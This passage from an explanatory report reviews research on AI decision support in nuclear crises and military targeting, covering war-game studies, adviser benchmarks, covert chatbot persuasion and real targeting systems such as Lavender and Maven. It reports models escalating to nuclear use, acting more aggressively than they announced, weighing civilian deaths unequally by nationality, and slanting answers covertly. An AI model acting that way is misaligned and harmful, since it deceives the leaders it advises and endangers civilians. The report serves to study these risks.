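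Unlike most decision support, these systems had instructions to persuade. But the result is still a reason for caution about long briefings, because a system that supplies 37 arguments for a strike may convince a reader by their number, even if several are wrong. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, which is too slow to help in a crisis that lasts only hours.

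A company or a hostile state might instead want an AI to slant its answers without anyone noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, it argued against some users' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

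The covert effort failed partly because four in ten of the people the researchers tried to influence never saw the message about basic income. Those who did changed their views only slightly, perhaps because the chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to the subject in a conversation about something else. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did.

A leader who asks an AI about a proposed strike is in a different position, because the slanted answer would be about the decision itself. A smaller test in the same project is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation on basic income,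 and some of the shift remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore change opinions when the user raises the subject. Opinions about social media may be easier to shift than a president's view of nuclear war, but even a small shift could change a close decision.

### When nobody can check the answer

Experiments on decisions to strike can show that AI advice changes them, as it did for the cadets with assistants, but whether it changes them for the worse depends on the values of whoever is judging. No test can show that 100,000 foreign deaths are too many to accept to save 20,000 soldiers' lives. Identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile, by contrast, has a correct answer, so researchers can measure exactly how often people trusted an AI too much.

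Parts of a casualty estimate are more like the aircraft, because an analyst with enough time could check them. These include how many people live near a bunker and how the blast would affect them. The West Point results may apply to that analyst, who can learn from feedback and has something to compare the software with, but they are much weaker evidence about the president who reads the total.

People also learn how far to trust a system by seeing it fail. One bad warning led participants in the nuclear study to ignore the next. Because nuclear crises are rare, users could mistake an untested system for a reliable one.

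In nearly all these experiments, people answer before they see any advice. This makes changes of mind easy to count, but people who have already committed to an answer are probably less influenced by advice than they would be in a crisis. A leader usually sees the estimated toll before forming a view. If the estimate shapes that first view, counting changes of mind will miss its effect. The nuclear study avoided this problem because participants read the AI's assessment along with the indicators and answered once.

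On the other hand, people might resist an AI more when the question is about values. The cadets' remarks about the robot suggest this, though their choices do not. High stakes could also make people either more or less likely to follow an AI. Someone who might start a nuclear war has a strong reason to check an AI's claims, but has less time and more fear than a person taking a survey.

In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) argues that repeated war games could fill this gap. Players would face the same crisis many times, some with AI decision support and some without it. Games would add the rivals and consequences that a survey lacks. But comparing only these two groups would repeat the main flaw of the nuclear study. To avoid it, a third group would have to receive the same estimates, in the same words, from human staff.

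## Language models in simulated crises

The effect of AI decision support on escalation depends on both what a model writes and how people respond to it. Most researchers have studied the writing indirectly, by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. These games show which moves a model picks when it is in charge. They are weaker evidence about its advice, because a model that escalates as a player may still describe a leader's options impartially.

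Research on language models in simulated crises began in 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, each of which ran all the nations in its own simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) gave models and national security experts an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

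### A tournament of nuclear crises

The best-known later study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intentions, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a side had escalated to nuclear actions, there was a 5 to 15% chance each turn that an accident would make its action more severe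 than the one it chose.

The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game outright. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, when the side with more territory would win.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also reports 95%, but for the milder finding that both sides made nuclear signals. Payne's paper reports both 95% figures. The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high because it includes games that reached any higher level, and two of those levels are threats rather than attacks.

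| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or above | Reached strategic threats or above | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of only 14 appearances, so the last column represents three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never did, but accidents escalated two of its lesser nuclear actions to that level.

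GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. On the final turn of a game it was losing, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them about national survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change.

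### How the models justified their moves

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about reputation. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but 70% of its actions in the middle of the escalation ladder were more aggressive than its announcements. In one game, it explained a large nuclear escalation by writing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". The declining power's briefing included a warning that backing down would bring challenges around the world, so Claude was partly repeating it.

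The models wrote little about the people their weapons would kill. Payne found that they typically discussed nuclear use as a tool. Claude described one limited strike as a way to show that it would not accept conventional defeat passively. Gemini threatened to launch against its opponent's cities and added that "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. It tried to limit its strikes to military targets and wrote that it was "explicitly avoiding population centers", though it never expressed horror.

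Payne suggests that models lack the fear that held leaders back in 1962, or that they learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The information they received may also have mattered. Each turn, a panel listed the effectiveness of both sides' forces and their share of total fighting power, but no estimate of deaths. The rules penalised nuclear combat through damage to the armed forces and did not count civilians. Adding an estimated death toll to the panel would be a simple way to test whether casualty estimates restrain a model.

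### Did the game cause the escalation?

Dustin League and William Dawson got a different result in their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026). The AI players avoided war in the first version, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives and not from the models' dispositions.

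League and Dawson offer this as a hypothesis, because they ran each version only a few times. In their game, unlike Payne's, the players began without set goals and could write any move instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have offered a rival explanation, that models learn from text containing many arguments for coercion and few for de-escalation.

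Payne's rules give some support to League and Dawson's suggestion. A player who made a concession lost territory and got almost nothing in return, which may be why no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Strategic threats also counted for much less unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. In one scenario, the players were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

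Payne anticipates part of this objection and concedes that the Cold War setting might have primed the models, but points out that they behaved very differently from one another in that setting, whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the setting, because the same rules could have made all three models escalate more, by different amounts.

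The 2024 work also suggests that the game and a model's training both affect escalation. Of the five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, the one that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the answers those people prefer. The rules were the same for every model, so they cannot explain that difference.

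A language model acting as referee may also contribute to escalation. In some games, a model decides or summarises what happened after each turn, and the other models respond to its account. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls one of the resulting risks "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that such games should be used to find faults in AI advisers, not to inform policy. Payne's tournament used fixed rules to settle outcomes, so this problem does not explain its results. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model could capture how strange people are, even if it imitated human decisions well. If so, games between models are better suited to testing the models than to showing how leaders would act.

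### Counting simulated civilian deaths

Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute came closer to measuring how models treat civilian deaths in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). Drinkall ran 90 simulated air wars with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each war, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns and could choose three actions per turn for each country.

Drinkall gave every strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks in a database. The toll was 10 for a power station, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Military targets had no estimate.

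All three models attacked purely civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The average toll per scored strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The scores reflect which targets the models picked, so a model could score high without considering how many people would die. They are also rough, because the death toll of a real attack depends on the time of day, the warning given and how many people are nearby. Drinkall therefore recommends using them to compare models, not to predict how many deaths a model would accept. Even so, the gap between Llama's and Gemini's scores suggests that an armed force makes a decision about civilian harm when it chooses which model to buy.

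### Two simple ways to reduce escalation

Some of this behaviour is easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They tried two adjustments that need no technical training. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

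| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, so telling the model what to consider worked better than giving it background knowledge. The de-escalation instruction reduced nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country per game to zero.

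Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, with ten games for each change, and their score measures escalation, not whether a country achieved its aims. If fewer than 50 words of instructions can more than halve escalation, a few words might also increase it, and a leader reading the output would not normally see those instructions. A model instructed to always consider de-escalation isn't neutral, although many people would prefer that slant in a nuclear crisis.

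### Models as advisers

In a newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) told eight models that they were advisers and asked them to recommend one of several courses of action in 151 scenarios. The project is a collaboration between the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and their five options were no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat and a nuclear attack.

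Every model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's tournament. It looks far more restrained as an adviser, partly because Payne's headline figures are shares of whole games, each with many chances to escalate. The models made about 650 choices in the tournament. By Payne's count, 28 of those made before a game's final turn were at the level of tactical nuclear use or above. The rate per choice was therefore between about 4%, if no final move reached that level, and about 11%, if every final move did. The remaining difference could come from the adviser's role, or from the absence of an opponent, a score or a deadline in this test. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to give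 a model the same crisis twice, once as the leader and once as the leader's adviser.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once could therefore bring a president a recommendation for a nuclear threat that the model would not have made on a second try. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating every question and shuffling the options. Consistent advice can still be escalatory, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended a nuclear attack most often.

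The models' recommendations varied widely depending on which country they advised. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

The fixed list of options also left out some of the advice the models would have given. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all the subjects in the benchmark, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives included a nuclear element.

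Recommending an option is different from writing the briefing that presents it. None of these studies asked a model to draft the options, so they do not show whether a model would include a no-launch option or estimate deaths on both sides. In the benchmark's published example, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and none of the five options comes with a death toll.

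### Are models swayed by wording?

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), Payne tested language models on choices like those in the disease problem. The models often took more risk when the wording stressed losses, as people do, and this effect was much larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. A model that helps write a briefing may therefore have been influenced by the wording of its sources.

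Pressure from other officials had a smaller effect in the nuclear benchmark. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Recommendations of a nuclear option rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not clearly change for the other five models. The added sentences contained new information, so this is not strictly a framing effect.

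Changing the language is a purer test because the facts stay the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models the same crises in several languages and ran each version 30 times. The country's position was desperate, balanced or dominant, depending on the crisis.

| Share of runs with a nuclear launch | Desperate: English / Japanese | Balanced: English / Japanese | Dominant: English / Japanese |
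|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |

Japanese text may contain more about the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the launch rates alone cannot confirm that. Models are also not always more restrained in languages other than English. Opus never launched from a balanced position in English but did so in 30% of runs in Portuguese, and Gemini 3 Flash was no more cautious in Japanese than in English. Two allied governments could ask the same model the same question in different languages and get different advice as a result.

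### Do models prefer to do nothing?

Research on moral dilemmas seems to point the other way. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. *CogBias* (2026) notes that this bias matters whenever a model has to weigh acting against not acting. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that the models they tested had a stronger omission bias than people did, and traced it to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

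A model with an omission bias may still advise a strike in a war game, where holding back has visible drawbacks and the instructions often describe it as a defeat. An informal test of newer models also suggests that the bias doesn't determine such choices. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians and that destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Four of the five models struck most of the time, although an omission bias should favour holding fire. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of this pattern, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it. Even so, a model given equal death tolls may not weigh them equally.

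Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral questions, however the questions were worded. This tendency could matter more to a leader than a steady preference for inaction, because such a model would tend to advise against either ordering a strike or ruling it out, depending on which the leader asked about. *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure omission bias in a way that does not depend on how the question is worded.

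## AI targeting systems in use and numerical limits on civilian deaths

Officers act on targeting estimates every day, whereas nobody has to act on the choices language models make when they play war games against one another. AI now supplies much of the material these officers work from. Armed forces have also long put a number on civilian deaths and based their next step on that number.

### Estimating deaths before a strike

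The US procedure, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), has five levels. Planners first establish what the target is and whether any homes, schools or other civilian buildings lie within reach of the weapon's effects. If some do, planners try to shrink the danger area, for example with a smaller bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. A strike that clears one of the first four levels can go ahead without any count of people. Planners estimate casualties only at the fifth level, when harm to civilian buildings looks unavoidable. In simplified form, the calculation is:

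casualties = floor area affected × people per unit of area × share of them harmed

Planners use tables that list the typical number of occupants for each kind of building by day and by night. Suppose a blast would reach 20,000 square feet of an apartment block and harm half the people in that area. If the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night, the estimate is 20 casualties at noon and 40 at midnight. This estimate leaves out people whose presence can't be predicted, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and assumes that the weapon works as designed.

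The casualty estimate can determine who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, as Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July. Officers further down the chain of command could approve the rest.

### How a limit becomes a permission

Such a threshold is meant to slow the deadliest strikes and make a senior politician answer for them. According to Gordon, commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold in Iraq, and all were approved. The review may have been a formality, or planners may have sent up only the strikes they could defend. To find out, historians would need a list of the strikes planners dropped or redesigned to stay under the limit.

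Marc Garlasco, who had been the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, told Salon in 2007 that up to 29 expected civilian deaths was not a problem in a strike on Saddam Hussein. The limit did not make 29 deaths lawful, because the laws of war set no fixed number, and 29 deaths could be excessive for a minor target. But officers who relied on the limit to identify which strikes raised hard questions could easily assume that strikes within it raised none.

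A threshold can also lead planners to change the estimate. If they move the strike on the apartment block from midnight to noon, the estimate falls from 40 to 20 and, if the tables are right, about 20 people escape harm, which is the purpose of the threshold. If they keep the strike at midnight but assume fewer people are home in order to meet the threshold, the estimate also falls to 20, but nobody is safer. The officer who approves the strike sees the same estimate in both cases.

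A limit on each strike does not cap total deaths. A single strike expected to kill 31 civilians would need Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval, but a hundred strikes expected to kill 29 each, or 2,900 in total, would not. The threshold also did not account for the odds of success. Human Rights Watch found in *Off Target* (2003) that none of the 50 acknowledged air strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed its intended target.

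### Lavender, Gospel and the permitted toll in Gaza

Much of what is publicly known about Israel's targeting systems comes from reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) described Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, had said that the army once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day.

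Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024) drew on interviews with six intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. A sample check had found that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It sometimes allowed more than 100 for a senior commander.

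The army denied much of this in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check each target independently and that it weighed the expected civilian harm of every strike individually.

In December 2024, a New York Times investigation reported similar numbers but emphasised orders. On the afternoon of 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack but said they remained lawful.

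| Account | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, Iraq in 2003 | More than 30 per strike needed Rumsfeld's approval | Expected civilian deaths |
| Abraham, Gaza in 2023 | 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Permitted civilian deaths |
| New York Times, Gaza, 7 October 2023 | 20 per strike | Civilians put at risk |
| New York Times, Gaza, 8 October 2023 | 500 a day for all strikes together | Civilians put at risk |

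The two Gaza figures of about 20 may not mean the same thing, because some people put at risk by a strike will survive it. The daily limit of 500 is the only one in the table that capped the total. Israeli officials called it a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might treat it as a quota to reach. The army removed it after two days, leaving no daily limit.

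Kahn and colleagues side with the view that commanders' rules mattered more than the software. They write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They make these claims in a footnote based on one Washington Post article, which isn't enough to settle how carefully operators checked targets. Keating, writing later, still repeats the account of officers acting as a "rubber stamp".

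The two views hardly conflict on the permitted toll, since Abraham's sources also said the army chose the limit of 15 or 20 deaths. But such a limit does more harm when software lengthens the list of targets. At 15 deaths per target, it would allow 1,500 deaths for a list of 100 militants and 555,000 for a list of 37,000 people. The larger figure is about a quarter of Gaza's population, and no commander is known to have approved or intended it. An officer who sets a limit per target is making a different decision when a program finds 100 targets a day than when analysts find 50 a year.

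### Maven in the war with Iran

The main American AI targeting system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. According to the Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, it uses data from sources including satellites, drones, radars, sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the system ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and rank targets during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

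Users of the Maven Smart System work from a digital map. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every American regional command had the system by March. By September a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir event in March. He narrowed a list of possible targets to one car in a parking lot, then turned the detection into a target, a plan of attack and an order with a few clicks. *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* quotes him as saying that the same work used to take hours and require people to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Public accounts do not make clear whether the map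 also displays an estimate of civilian deaths.

Kahn and colleagues write that before the Iran war, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people, where the older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. During the war, information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

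A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of how little time senior officers could have spent on any single estimate. That figure is not the time available to review each target, because many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war.

Speed might still save lives if the extra information helped officers avoid civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's software had reduced harm in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. Civilian harm rose after that, but this does not establish that Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so the software and the permissive rules came close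 together, as they did in Gaza.

Shabibi also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men who, according to the survivor, were farm workers driving him home. The US military rejected his claim. The detection did not show who was inside the vehicle, and standard casualty estimates leave out passing cars.

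### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's role remains unresolved.

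Several news reports blame outdated data. If they are right, Minab shows a weakness in every casualty estimate. A planner whose records show a military building will count the soldiers likely to be there, and may calculate correctly from those records even if the strike would kill a hundred children. A limit of 30 civilian deaths, or even zero, would not prevent such a strike, because the estimate would fall within the limit.

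Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI could speed up this type of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Keating writes that Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. A second check could catch an old map if it draws on newer data, but it would probably repeat the mistake if it uses the same data.

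### The false report about a Chinese ship

A false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components shows how an AI error can come to look reliable. Lillis and Cohen revealed the error on CNN on 18 September 2026, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN learned. An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

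The second step may have mattered as much as the first. Officers recognize a standard report and know what work normally goes into it. They might have questioned a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but the familiar format suggested that an analyst had already done so. The layout could have reassured readers much as the "well tested" label reassured the West Point cadets. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers had always passed on claims without asking where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

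The military came close to acting. According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials caught the error when they looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI. CNN did not name the officials or explain what made them look again, and it could not establish what the ship was carrying.

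One source said the episode "almost started a war". The boarding nearly happened, but it is the source's judgement that it would have led to war. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, a seizure of its own or something worse.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The account of the ship still depends on CNN's anonymous sources.

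### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, but correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed that an Iranian F-14 was descending towards them. One man reported a military code, and others called out a falling altitude, which the system's recordings contradict. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took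 off. The inquiry suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

The crew overrode a correct reading, but there is little sign that they distrusted the machine. They seem to have misread the display as showing a fighter because they expected an attack. Training people to trust software more would not prevent that kind of misreading, though it would help a crew that disbelieves the software.

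The software was wrong about the ship in 2026 and right about the airliner in 1988. In either case, checking the underlying data would have revealed the mistake. Officials did check in 2026, when aircraft were already in the air. The crew of the Vincennes had minutes and were under fire, and nobody corrected the altitude error in time. In laboratory tests, people were also better at resisting wrong advice when they could check it, but they knew that checking was their task.

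### From choosing targets to widening a war

None of these cases shows that a casualty estimate led a leader to escalate. Rumsfeld approved strikes in a war that George W. Bush had already started. Israeli officers applied their limits after their government had gone to war, and Maven's users worked through their lists on Donald Trump's order. In Gaza, the decision to fight a much more violent war came first and seems to have led to the higher limit on civilian deaths.

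Summers explains that, in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. In Summers's hypothetical example, a strike on a senior enemy commander in a crowded district could be legal and have an acceptable estimate of civilian harm, yet still break up a coalition or turn a mediator against the attacking country. The estimate uses a count of occupants per 1,000 square feet and covers the people near the explosion. It doesn't help a leader who is deciding whether to widen a war predict how the enemy will reply.

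Officers in a long campaign also make the same kind of decision thousands of times and can learn from the results, if anyone collects them, while a president may face the choice to escalate only once. The officers work under rules that someone else wrote, but a president can change the rules.

Targeting systems could plausibly contribute to escalation because a leader who receives a rising count of destroyed targets may think that success is near and order more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He said the systems generate as many targets as possible and do not address whether hitting them will win the war. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted,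 yet the war went on. Feldstein's view is an expert's interpretation, and testing it would require records of what Trump was told before each expansion of the war.

The case of the Chinese ship is the closest of these to a decision about escalation, because boarding the ship could have drawn in a second nuclear power. The false information concerned the cargo, and no public account mentions an estimate of deaths. No one has reported who ordered the interception or whether that person had asked what China would do.

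## How to present options when every outcome is bad

A good briefing can prompt a leader to ask how the other side would respond and make other gaps in an estimate easier to notice. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested few on people who make military decisions. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where patients often choose between bad outcomes and researchers can run trials on how to describe those outcomes.

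Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options for a test or treatment, with their benefits and harms. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of medical trials, combined 209 studies with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge than people who received usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were probably more likely to choose an option that matched their values.

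Helping people make choices that fit their values is a benefit in medicine, but it may not be one in war. Patients decide mainly about their own bodies, so a choice that fits their values is usually a good result. A better layout can correct a leader's misunderstanding, but it can't make the leader care about other people's lives. A president who cares little about foreign civilians could understand a clear briefing perfectly and still order a strike that fits those values.

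### A display that steers towards a limited strike

Suppose a government has 150,000 soldiers in a war that is going badly, against an enemy with a few nuclear weapons. Its planners think the enemy's commanders are in a bunker at the edge of a city. Software drafts this summary for the government's leader.

| Option | Chance of success | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Precision strike on the bunker | 80% | Saves up to 9,000 of our soldiers; 84% fewer deaths than option 2 |
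| 2. Full strike | 95% | Saves up to 9,000 of our soldiers; 1.4 million deaths |
| 3. No action | 0% | 9,000 of our soldiers die |

Every entry is true in some sense. Both strikes are nuclear. The one on the bunker would kill 218,000 people, 84% fewer than 1.4 million, and has an 80% chance of destroying the bunker if the commanders are there. Without a strike, planners expect to lose about 9,000 soldiers over the next 90 days. But the number 218,000 appears nowhere in the entries, and most readers would probably see the first option as a sensible middle course between mass killing and defeat.

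### Listing the choice not to strike

"No nuclear strike now" is a more accurate name for the third option than "no action", because the army would keep fighting with conventional weapons. Slovic and colleagues want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. In Weiner's survey, more people declined to launch when the list included that choice, and Weiner told Scientific American that it should have "equal visual and audio support".

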